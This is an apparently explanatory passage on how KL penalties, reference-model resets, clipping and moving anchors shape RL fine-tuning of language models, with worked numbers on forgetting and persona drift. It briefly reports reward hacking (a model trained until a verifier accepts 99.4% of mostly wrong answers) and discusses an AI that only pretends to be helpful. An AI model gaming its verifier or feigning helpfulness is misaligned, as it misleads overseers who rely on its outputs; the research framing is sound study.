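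In practice, staying near the reference model may help if that model rarely cheats. Moya and colleagues started with a model that lacked this advantage. They fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a digit-replacement task, using equal numbers of right answers and hacks (wrong answers the verifier would accept), along with some answers it would reject. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were right.

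If the fine-tuned model reproduced the even mix in its training data, the tilted optimum would preserve that mix at any β, so about half of the accepted answers would be right. That is far better than 2.2% but no better than the reference. Moya and colleagues instead revealed the true correctness of a random quarter of the accepted responses during training and used those labels to discourage hacks. Accuracy on the test prompts reached 95.2%.

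## What limits drift when there is no penalty

Setting β to zero removes the penalty for diverging from the reference model, yet many runs without it neither collapse nor lose the model's other skills. This is partly because, in ordinary RL, the policy learns only from responses it already produces, and most algorithms limit how much it can change before it generates new ones.

### Learning from the model's own responses

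In SFT, the training text can come from anywhere. Suppose a developer takes the earlier math problem with four possible responses and fine-tunes on right answers that another model wrote in the odd voice. Every example makes that voice more likely, however rarely the model used it before. The resulting policy always gives the right answer in the odd voice, and it is 3.00 nats from the reference. RL can reinforce only the responses it samples. At the start, four-fifths of the right answers are in the assistant voice, so that voice gets most of the reinforcement. The nearest policy that is always right keeps this 4:1 ratio and is 1.39 nats from the reference.

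Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether RL forgets less than SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot controller on picking up a can. For the language models, RL used GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty (β = 0). SFT used the same prompts, and stronger models wrote the answers to the mathematics and chemistry questions. For each method, they trained many models with different settings and plotted the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on older benchmarks. As the new skill improved, scores on the older benchmarks barely changed under RL but fell under SFT. The fall was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large drops on the older benchmarks.

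Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of complete runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they used a tiny image classifier. They first trained it to recognize clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4, so many different policies were equally correct, as with the two voices. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

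On the digit task, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), whichever method had trained the network (R² = 0.96). The opposite direction of KL, which the textbook penalty uses, fit forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93), while measures of how far the parameters had moved reached at most 0.58. The 0.96 figure that Lambert gives in his lecture comes from this image classifier. For the language models, R² was 0.71.

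Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which always-correct labels were closest to the starting network's own outputs. Training on these labels with SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore came from the solution it reached, not from anything special about its updates.

A comparison of four methods on the chemistry questions identified what leads RL to nearby solutions.

| Method | Trains on its own current responses | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
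|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | yes | yes | low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | yes | no | low |
| SimPO | no | yes | high |
| SFT | no | no | high |

1–0 Reinforce samples responses and trains only on the correct ones, yet it behaves similarly to GRPO. This counts against an explanation that Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to Lai and colleagues, that RL preserves earlier abilities because it learns from negative examples.

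Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1, an idealized form of RL converges to the always-right policy closest to its starting point. The proof assumes that each update fits the policy almost perfectly to its own right answers, and that the set of possible policies has a mathematical property that neural networks generally lack. The simple learner described earlier takes small steps instead, and its ratio between the voices grew to 32:1. An always-right policy with that ratio is 1.52 nats from the reference, compared with the minimum of 1.39. So although RL tends to find nearby solutions, it is not guaranteed to find the closest one.

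### Retention with and without the penalty

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the penalty itself. They trained four Llama and Qwen assistants, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or the number puzzle Countdown. They measured the gain on the trained task and the average loss across the other tasks, a mathematics test and two safety tests. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The results for the two larger models, in percentage points, were as follows.

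| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

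These GRPO runs used β = 0.05. Setting β to 0 made little difference to the balance of gains and losses, except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. This exception matters because it includes the row where GRPO lost the most even with the penalty, and because following instructions is the closest of the three tasks to an assistant's everyday work.

Clipping, the usual limit on each update, can't explain the retention, because Chen and colleagues updated the policy immediately after sampling and so had nothing to clip. GRPO's advantage calculation wasn't essential either. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that lacks this calculation, learned less but also forgot little in most cases, although Llama lost 7.7 points after instruction training.

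The responses don't have to come from the latest version of the model, which is useful because large runs often reuse them. SFT on correct responses from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, but when Chen and colleagues generated new responses at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched its usual accuracy with little or no forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study RL on old samples.

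Chen and colleagues found a weaker correlation between KL and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did, at 0.52 across their smaller models. After SFT on its own answers to knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks at a KL of only 3.0. After GRPO on Countdown, it lost only 0.9 points at a KL of 34.9. KL depends partly on response length, so comparisons between tasks are rough. Even so, a developer could not pick one KL value as a safe limit for every task.

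### Two behaviors competing for probability

RL retains old behavior well, which is surprising if one thinks of SFT as covering every kind of response in its target and RL as concentrating on one. Chen and colleagues modeled this with bell curves, one for the old behavior and one for the new. When the starting policy was a single curve, RL forgot more than SFT, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old behavior compared with 0.64. When the policy started with a separate curve for each behavior, RL could move the new curve and leave the old one nearly intact, while SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap. But RL began to forget when the new curve had to move much further.

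Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan worked out this two-mode example mathematically in March 2026. Let s be the share of probability on the old behavior, and suppose that the two behaviors never overlap and the model already represents both correctly. SFT on new examples alone then minimizes

−ln(1 − s).

This loss is 1.39 at s = 0.75, 0.69 at s = 0.5 and zero at s = 0. Training therefore removes the old behavior completely, although the model could have kept it and still learned the new one equally well.

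For RL with a KL penalty, they consider a target that gives the old behavior a share α. The loss is

s · ln(s/α) + (1 − s) · ln( (1 − s)/(1 − α) ),

which is zero only when s = α, so the old behavior keeps its share. If the behaviors are overlapping bell curves, training can also distort the old one, but this pressure shrinks roughly as exp(−d²/8), where d is the distance between them in standard deviations. The factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8.

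This result does not explain retention at β = 0, because the old behavior is in the target only because of the penalty. Without a penalty, the average reward is s times the old behavior's reward plus (1 − s) times the new one's. If the new behavior earns more, the average is highest at s = 0. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove the same for a related objective that gives extra weight to high rewards. They also show that when the behaviors overlap, a penalty that is too weak does not preserve the old one.

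Chen and colleagues nevertheless saw little forgetting at β = 0. This is probably because the two-mode example has no prompts, so the old and new behaviors must compete for the same probability, whereas a language model uses most of its skills on different prompts. A reward for solving Countdown does not penalize comforting a nervous speaker, so any loss of that skill is a side effect of shared parameters.

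The example applies better to behaviors that compete on the same prompt, such as giving a mathematical answer in the assistant voice or in an odd one. If the reward favors the odd voice even slightly, unpenalized RL pushes the model away from the assistant voice, and sampling from the current policy makes the change gradual but doesn't prevent it.

### How clipping limits one round

PPO, GRPO and DAPO also limit how far the policy moves before it generates new responses. For each token they compare the current policy with the one that produced the sample, using the importance weight w = π_θ / π_old. With advantage A, the token contributes

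min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

to the objective. A common value of ε is 0.2, which bounds the ratio at 1.2 from above. If a token had a probability of 0.01 when sampled and its advantage is positive, its own gradient disappears once the probability passes 0.012. If the advantage is negative, the gradient disappears below 0.008. Clipping never blocks an update that brings the probability back toward 0.01. It is not a hard barrier, however, because updates to other tokens change the same parameters and can carry this one past the limit.

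The policy then generates a new batch, and the next limit starts from 0.012. After n rounds, the token's probability can reach 0.01 · 1.2ⁿ.

| Rounds of sampling | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 0.38 |
| 22 | 0.55 |

The first round adds about 0.0002 nats of divergence at that position, but after 22 rounds the policy is about 1.9 nats from where it began. With DAPO's upper limit of 1.28, the token's probability can pass 0.5 in 16 rounds. A habit with a probability of 0.9 can fall below 0.01 in 21 rounds. *DAPO*'s objective does not include the starting model, so it does not measure the total divergence.

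Few tokens will move at the maximum rate every round, since much of the gradient is noise that partly cancels. But a small, consistent preference in the reward can accumulate over hundreds of rounds. If a recipe makes only one update per batch, w starts at 1 and clipping has almost no effect, so the learning rate is the main limit on each step.

### Measuring divergence from the sampling policy

The ratio also crudely measures how much a policy has changed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 multiplies it by 100, so clipping blocks the update, though it moves only about 1% of the total probability. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the total, but the ratio is 0.81 and clipping allows it. The tokens that clipping affects most often are useful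 for reasoning. *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)* (2026), a documentation page for the RL training library verl, lists numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Thus".

Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, instead uses a direct estimate of the divergence between the two policies. In the simplest version, the estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. DPPO drops a token's gradient if this change already exceeds a threshold and the update would increase it further. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) also contrasts DPPO's limit on the absolute change with PPO's limit on the relative change.

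The new limit is looser for rare behaviors. With an illustrative threshold of 0.1, a token's probability could rise from 0.01 to 0.11 in one round and pass 0.5 in five rounds, compared with 22 under ordinary clipping. This helps a model learn rare but useful reasoning steps, and it would also let a rare, unwelcome habit spread faster if the reward favored it.

DPPO is designed to keep training stable despite the numerical gap between the generating and training programs. This gap also grew before Ring-Zero's smaller model crashed. Rare tokens make the problem worse for clipping, because a tiny rounding difference can produce a large ratio even when the absolute difference in probability is small.

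Qi and colleagues tested several methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a stable method should have approached 100% accuracy. Methods with no limit collapsed as the gap between the training program and the text-generating program grew, despite the very low learning rates typical of this kind of training. DPPO stayed stable and came close to a perfect score, but it collapsed when they measured divergence from the old policy's probabilities as recalculated by the training program. Those probabilities leave out the disagreement between the two programs, so the limit has to use the probabilities from the program that generated the text.

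In another test, they blocked only updates that had lowered the probability of a token in a poorly scoring response by at least 0.5. This alone stabilized training, although at most 0.5% of updates were that large. So a run can be stable while almost all of its updates are unrestricted, which leaves much room for gradual drift.

According to Lambert, GLM-5 and Kimi's recent models use related methods. Kimi sets an interval for the log ratio between the two policies, and GLM-5 uses IcePop. Both drop the gradients of tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the policies, instead of clipping their ratios. These methods are most needed in long agent tasks, where the policy may change before a response is finished. In TMax, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5.

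None of these methods anchors a persona, because the sampling policy changes along with the model. Suppose that over 300 steps an assistant gradually replaces its warm reply to the nervous speaker with the blunt one. By the end, the sampling policy gives the blunt reply just as often as the model does, so the divergence between the two is close to zero and DPPO blocks nothing. A fixed reference model would still give the warm reply 90% of the time, so a KL penalty on such prompts would reflect the whole change.

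### Skills and character in the retention tests

The evidence that RL causes little forgetting comes mostly from tests of skill. Shenfeld and colleagues tested common sense, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. Their only benchmark related to honesty was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. They also measured how similar the models' internal representations of Wikipedia paragraphs were to the original model's, on a scale where 1 means unchanged, and found 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. This is good evidence that RL changes a model less than SFT does, but representations of encyclopedia text show little about how a model treats users.

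Chen and colleagues came closer to testing character by including WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, which cover harmful requests and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. However, their main results average these two tests with three tests of skill. Llama's average loss of 3.4 points after instruction training could in principle hide a 17-point fall on one of the five. Kaplan's medical-advice experiments exposed the same risk.

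Chen and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's replies to ordinary requests with those of GPT-4. Llama won 41.6% of comparisons before training. After Countdown training, it won 42.0% with RL and none with SFT. Qwen's win rate fell from 36.5% to 34.6% with RL and to 0.4% with SFT. These figures are the most encouraging evidence that an assistant's general manner survives RL, but they could miss a shift from warmth to flattery, since a judge might prefer both equally often. The runs were also short, with two passes over at most 13,000 prompts, and the standard RL setup included a KL penalty (β = 0.05).

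## Resetting the reference model during training

Developers who want the stability of a KL penalty in a long training run can periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Right after this reference reset, the two models are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero. The penalty grows again as the policy moves away from the new reference, until the next reset. The reset doesn't change the policy's parameters, so any earlier change in its behavior remains.

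### DeepSeek's schedule

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The run started from a base model and lasted 10,400 steps, with β = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.000003. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long until step 8,200 and 65,536 tokens after that. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The run therefore had 26 reference models. The original base model was the reference for the first 400 steps, under 4% of the run, and the last reference was the policy from step 10,000. The KL penalty never measured change over more than the latest 400 steps, though researchers often cite R1-Zero as an example of RL with a KL penalty.

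*DeepSeek-R1* says the schedule balances exploration and stability, because a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps. The first RL stage of R1 itself used the same β and schedule. It also used very loose clipping, with ε = 10 instead of the common 0.2. A token's probability could rise elevenfold in one round of sampling before clipping blocked its gradient. The lower limit on the probability ratio, 1 − 10, is below zero, so clipping never blocked a decrease. DeepSeek found that tighter clipping removed the gradients of too many tokens.

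R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning despite the KL penalty. Once a reference model also mixes languages, penalizing divergence from it no longer discourages the policy from mixing them. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

### NVIDIA's resets

NVIDIA made resets central to its Prolonged RL (ProRL) method. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of about 16,000 GPU hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The training set had 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

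The developers kept a k3 penalty with β = 0.0001. They argue that the case for removing it applies mostly to base models, and their starting model could already reason coherently. In short comparison runs, the penalty also slowed entropy collapse, in which a model's next-token probabilities concentrate on a few choices and it stops exploring.

They reset the reference when scores on a validation set of mathematics, coding, science, instruction-following and puzzle tasks fell sharply or stopped improving, rather than on a fixed schedule. When they extended the first run without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems suddenly dropped. At other times, progress stalled while the KL from the reference spiked. Each "hard reset" replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and cleared the optimizer's state (AdamW's running averages of past gradients).

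Training consisted of eight consecutive runs. The second used the same settings as the first after a hard reset, and validation scores began rising again. The third also added instruction-following data, the fourth and fifth penalized responses that failed to end properly, the sixth and seventh doubled the number of responses per question to 32, and the eighth doubled the context limit. By the end, the model had gained 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the original model often put its answers in a box instead of the required tags.

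Only the second run comes close to a test of resets, and it changed the reference and the optimizer state together. The usual explanation, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) repeats, is that KL from a fixed reference builds up until the penalty dominates the objective and suppresses learning. That fits a plateau and Skywork's stalled run. It fits a KL spike less well, since a spike means that the policy is moving quickly despite the penalty. Clearing the optimizer's averages, rather than resetting the reference, may have restored stability in those cases.

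Resets also did not sustain gains indefinitely. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports sustained gains over more than 3,000 steps with periodic resets. In a later article, NVIDIA acknowledged that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance stagnated or began to fall.

No part of the validation set measured how the model treats users, so the scores don't show whether its manner changed.

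### Ten resets and a weaker penalty

The tilt formula shows how far a series of resets can take a policy. Suppose each stage trains until it reaches its optimum, with the same reward and the same β throughout. The first stage ends at

π_1(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ),

where ∝ means "equal after renormalizing". The second stage applies the same tilt to π_1, so its optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(2r(y)/β). After n stages,

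π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( n · r(y)/β ).

A single stage with coefficient β/n has exactly this optimum. Ten stages at β = 0.1 therefore end at the same policy as one stage at β = 0.01. They multiply the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by e^100, or about 10^43, compared with 22,000 after one stage. (With GRPO's k3 penalty in the loss, the optimum has a different form and the β/n rule is not exact, but the effects of successive stages still compound.)

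In the math problem with four possible responses, the ratio between the two voices stays at 4:1 through any number of stages, as long as all right answers receive the same reward. But if, as before, responses in the odd voice get an extra 0.01 for tidy formatting, each stage at β = 0.1 lowers the ratio by about 10%.

| Stages completed | Odd voice's share of answers | KL from the stage's reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
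|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.0012 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 65% | 0.0012 | 1.86 |
| 30 | 83% | 0.0007 | 2.32 |
| 50 | 97% | 0.0001 | 2.84 |

The odd voice would stay at 22% with a fixed reference, however long training continued, but it takes over with resets. The KL used in the penalty stays near zero throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the policy had barely changed. Also recording the KL from the original model would reveal the drift.

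Real stages usually stop before reaching their optimum, so they fall short of this result. The idealized natural-gradient learner shows what stopping early does. At any moment its policy is proportional to the stage's reference times exp(s · r), where s is the strength of the tilt. Within a stage, s starts at zero and grows at the rate 1 − βs, so after time t it has reached

s = (1 − e^(−βt)) / β.

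Each later stage starts from a reference tilted by the stages before it, so the strengths of the tilts add up. The table compares several schedules over a total training time of 100, with β = 0.1 and the same formatting bonus.

| Reference model | Total tilt s | Same optimum as one stage at β = | Odd voice's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10 | 0.10 | 22% |
| Replaced at time 50 | 20 | 0.050 | 23% |
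| Replaced every 10 | 63 | 0.016 | 32% |
| Replaced every 1 | 95 | 0.011 | 39% |
| No penalty | 100 | 0.010 | 40% |

Ten unfinished stages produce a total tilt of 63 instead of 100. With very frequent resets, the penalty has so little time to build up that the run is nearly the same as one without it. In every row with regular resets, the tilt would keep growing if training continued, so a reset anchor slows the policy's movement away from the original model without limiting how far it can go.

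### Why the route can matter

If ten resets have the same theoretical endpoint as a weaker fixed penalty, a developer could lower β instead. Resets may still be useful because real training can stall before that endpoint or reach a different one.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a way training can get stuck, called coverage collapse. Ordinary gradient steps favor responses that are already common, so a fairly good, common response can gain probability at the expense of a better but less common one. Average reward rises while the best response almost disappears, and progress stalls because the policy rarely produces the response it needs to learn from. The paper proves that this can happen even with exact gradients and a starting model that gives the best response at least a sixth of the time. In its example, the number of training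 steps needed to get within ε of the highest possible reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε.

A fixed KL penalty does not prevent the collapse in this example. To let the policy get within ε of the highest reward, the penalty must be roughly as small as ε, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after it has almost stopped producing the best response. With resets, the penalty can be strong because each stage needs only a small improvement. For simplified policies that learn on top of frozen features, Huang and colleagues prove that several algorithms with resets reach near-optimal reward efficiently. One of these algorithms uses the squared loss from the Kimi models' training, which they analyze as resetting its reference implicitly.

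The theorem guarantees that the policy can reach the optimum wherever it is. This helps a developer who wants the highest reward, but it does not protect the model's persona.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that resetting the reference model during RLHF on a summarization task led the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters affect the reward less. The reward model was more accurate there, so the policy had fewer errors to exploit. Penalizing large gradients directly worked better than resets, and outperformed a KL penalty across the paper's experiments. Resets may therefore reduce over-optimization even though they allow more drift. But a more accurate reward model protects a trait only if the people who supplied its training preferences cared about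 that trait.

Fixed and moving references also protect different things. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) studies abilities that a model gains during RL and then loses later in the same run. It tested fixed references with β = 0.001 and β = 0.01. On coding problems, the starting model could already solve nearly everything within 64 attempts. The stronger penalty preserved most of this ability but sharply limited further improvement. On mathematics, both penalties limited improvement without reliably preventing the losses. A fixed reference can't preserve a solution that it rarely produced. A recent copy of the policy can, because it reflects what the policy has learned during training, but it also reflects what the policy has lost, so it can't preserve an old manner that is already gone.

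### Other triggers and running averages

In Regularized Policy Gradient, Zhang and colleagues replace the reference model either every K optimizer steps or when a moving average of the KL per token exceeds a target. The second rule removes the old reference when its pull on the policy has become strongest. That makes sense if the aim is to limit each round of change, and they explicitly want the policy to be able to leave its initial checkpoint. A developer trying to preserve a persona would want to respond to a high KL in the opposite way, such as by strengthening the penalty or pausing to inspect the model.

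*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically resets the reference model for a similar purpose. Its reward favors shorter reasoning, and a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. The updated reference slows the change enough for the model to adapt.

The reference can also move a little at every step. *EMA Policy Gradient* replaces the fixed reference with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's parameters, as does *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), a method from Google DeepMind for RLHF. After each step, WARP updates the average by

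θ_ema ← (1 − μ) · θ_ema + μ · θ, with μ = 0.01.

The original model's share of this average halves every 69 steps. It is 1.8% after 400 steps and almost zero by the end of WARP's 9,000-step runs. If the policy moves steadily, the average trails it by about 100 steps, while R1-Zero's reference trailed by 200 on average. An EMA anchor is therefore a smoother form of reset and, like R1-Zero's resets, it eventually stops tying the policy to the original persona.

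Ramé and colleagues tested the EMA anchor by training Gemma 7B as a conversational assistant. With no penalty, the policy's KL from its starting model reached 200 nats within about 1,000 steps. A fixed reference with β = 0.1 prevented this, but the reward soon stopped rising. With the same β, the EMA anchor led to higher rewards, and it gave more reward than the fixed references at a given KL from the original model. This suggests that a moving anchor can help a policy gain more reward for the same amount of drift, although it sets no final limit on the drift.

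### Returning toward the original weights

WARP has two further steps, and the last of them does bring back the original model. After training two policies separately, the developers merge their parameters, then blend the result with the model from which both started:

θ_new = 0.7 · θ_start + 0.3 · θ_merged.

The blended model becomes the starting point for another round. Blending removes 70% of the parameter change made in each round, but the remaining changes can accumulate over several rounds, so blending alone does not limit the total distance. At the end, WARP also blends the final merged model with the original fine-tuned assistant, in proportions a developer can choose after training. Moving toward the original lowered the KL by a larger percentage than it lowered the reward.

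These later steps appear to account for most of WARP's improvement. In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral, where a positive score means judges preferred Gemma, the policy trained with only the EMA anchor scored 0.07, about the same as the existing Gemma release at 0.08. One full round of WARP scored 0.13 and three rounds scored 0.18, after which scores stopped improving.

Blending parameters has an advantage over any KL penalty for preserving a persona because it affects the model's behavior on every prompt, including kinds missing from the RL training set. But blending two models' parameters may not produce a character partway between theirs. Ramé and colleagues measured reward, KL, general preference and skills, which would not necessarily show whether it did.

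*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) repeatedly resets the policy toward the initial model during training. Elastic Reset also keeps a running average of the policy, but it periodically replaces the policy itself with that average and then resets the average to the initial model. From there, the average gradually moves toward the new policy. The method needs no KL penalty because the resets pull the policy back.

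Elastic Reset can limit the policy's total distance from the original model, which reference resets cannot, but only if the resets are frequent enough. Suppose training pushes the policy in one direction at a constant speed, and the average uses WARP's update rate of 0.01. With a reset every 100 steps, the policy just after a reset stays within about 100 steps of drift from the original, however long training lasts. With a reset every 400 steps, almost nothing of the original remains in the average when it replaces the policy, and the limit rises to about 16,500 steps of drift.

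The method achieved higher reward with less drift than the standard KL penalty on a small translation benchmark, a task of writing positive film reviews, and a technical question-answering chatbot based on LLaMA-7B. These tests resemble early RLHF much more than a reasoning run of thousands of steps. In a long reasoning run, frequently moving the model back toward the original could also erase useful skills before the model had fully learned them.

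## Which persona a KL penalty protects

A KL penalty limits how far RL can move a policy if the reference model stays frozen, but not if developers keep replacing it. Whether that limit keeps an assistant in character depends on which characters the reference model simulates and how much KL it takes to switch between them. Switching takes surprisingly little KL when the reference is a base model.

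### Conditioning a predictor on reward

Hubinger and colleagues make the best case that the penalty preserves something valuable. A pretrained model predicts text, and RL might leave it a predictor that behaves as if it had learned that the text it is predicting received a high reward. They call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. Alternatively, RL might produce an agent that pursues reward or some goal of its own. A developer can try to choose a reward that points a predictor to a safe character, but an agent would keep its goal whatever character the developer chose.

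The KL penalty favors the predictor because the penalized optimum is the reference model after a Bayesian update on the reward, as Korbak and colleagues proved. Hubinger and colleagues describe the update without a penalty as infinite, as if the high reward were certain. They also expect a penalty to preserve the network's general ability to predict text, which would keep training from discarding everything except a part that seeks reward.

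Suppose the reference model is a weighted mix of personas, in which persona i has weight w_i and gives response y with probability p_i(y). The update multiplies each persona's weight by the average of exp(r/β) over its responses, then renormalizes the weights. If rewards are 0 or 1 and β is small, that average is nearly proportional to how often the persona is right. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

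| Persona on a math problem | Share in the base model | How often it is right | Share after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient tutor | 20% | 60% | 38% |
| Terse contest solver | 5% | 90% | 14% |
| Everyone else | 75% | 20% | 48% |

The update shifts probability toward personas that solve the problem, but it leaves substantial probability on the others. No single persona ends up with nearly all the probability, however small β becomes.

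Hubinger and colleagues point out that a developer may not know which character the reward has selected. Both "a very helpful AI" and an AI pretending to be helpful can earn a reward for helpfulness. If they earn equal rewards, the optimal policy under the KL penalty keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model, so the penalty favors the sincere AI only if the reference model already did.

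The result also describes the best possible policy, which a network may be unable to represent. Dymetman gives an example with three right answers. One policy keeps them in their original proportions and is right 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single answer and is right 98% of the time. Dymetman's numbers imply that the second policy scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064. If the three answers came from three personas, a small β would largely eliminate two of them to gain five percentage points of accuracy.

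### How much KL a persona needs

The illustration assumed that a language model is a mix of personas. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, justify this by splitting a model's distribution according to the sources of its training text. Some sources are polite and others are toxic, so the components behave differently. The split is a way of writing the model's probabilities and doesn't require the network to contain a separate part for each persona. For any one prompt,

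π_ref(y) = Σ w_i · p_i(y),

where the weights add up to 1 and depend on the prompt.

No term in this sum is negative, so π_ref(y) is at least as large as any single term:

π_ref(y) ≥ w_i · p_i(y), and therefore p_i(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ 1/w_i.

This holds for every response. Taking the logarithm and averaging over persona i's own responses gives

KL(p_i ‖ π_ref) = Σ p_i(y) · ln( p_i(y) / π_ref(y) ) ≤ −ln w_i.

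The left side is the KL divergence of a policy that has fully become persona i. If the persona has a weight of 1%, this divergence is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, over a whole response, however long. If the weight is one in a million, it is at most 13.8 nats.

The length of the response doesn't matter because the reference model also conditions on the text so far. Suppose a persona with a 1% probability under the reference model opens with a sentence that it is 99 times as likely to write as the other personas are. That sentence accounts for 3.9 nats. The reference model now gives the persona a 50% probability, so the rest of the response can add at most ln 2, or 0.7 nats, even if it continues for thousands of tokens.

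Hutter uses the same inequality in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* to show that a predictor that starts with a mix of hypotheses soon predicts almost as well as one that knew the true source all along. This means a KL penalty does less to discourage a change of character when the reference model is better at continuing in character.

The next table converts the bound into reward. The weights are again illustrative, because a real model's weights would depend on how one divides its behavior into personas.

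| Weight in the reference model | Largest KL (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.001 | Penalty at β = 0.1 | β = 0.1, averaged over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.0046 | 0.46 | 0.0005 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.0138 | 1.38 | 0.0014 |

At β = 0.001, becoming the 1% persona would raise a policy's net reward if it led to one more correct answer per 217 questions. For the one-in-a-million persona, it would need to lead to one more per 72. A formatting bonus can also offset the penalty. If the 1% persona earns an extra 0.01 this way, its share at the optimum rises from 1% to over 99%. With the same bonus at β = 0.1, its share rises only to 1.1%.

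Averaging the penalty over tokens, as GRPO does, removes most of the protection of a larger β. It also makes a change of persona cheaper in longer responses. The total stays below the same limit while the number of tokens grows, so in a 10,000-token response the last column would shrink by another factor of ten. (GRPO also rescales rewards, so these figures show the direction of the effect and not its exact size in a given run.)

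The bound applies only to the textbook direction of the penalty, which puts the policy first. Suppose the personas never give the same response, and the policy plays the 1% persona almost always and the others one time in a million in total, in their old proportions. The textbook divergence is still 4.6 nats, but the reversed one is 13.6 and grows without limit as the other personas become rarer. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions during training and found a similar imbalance. Raising β sharply reduced the textbook divergence, while the reversed one fell much more slowly. A developer who watches only the textbook KL can therefore miss the loss of behavior the reference model used to show.

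### Starting from a trained assistant

Some of a base model's characters already resemble an assistant. Anthropic describes a study in which researchers recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 characters. The largest source of variation, which the researchers call the Assistant Axis, ran from roles such as consultant and analyst to roles such as ghost and hermit. They found a very similar axis in base versions of some of the models, where it was associated with therapists, consultants and coaches.

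So a base model does have the material for an assistant, but a penalty toward it also preserves the ghosts and hermits.

A trained assistant is a much better reference for this purpose. Suppose that, on ordinary requests, a base model plays a courteous helper 20% of the time and a contemptuous character 1% of the time. Fine-tuning raises the helper to 99% and reduces the contemptuous character to one in a million. If the characters rarely give the same responses, each character's KL from each reference is close to its upper limit.

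| | Base model as reference | Trained assistant as reference |
|---|---|---|
| KL of the courteous helper | 1.6 | 0.01 |
| KL of the contemptuous character | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Extra penalty for contempt at β = 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.38 |
| Extra penalty for contempt at β = 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

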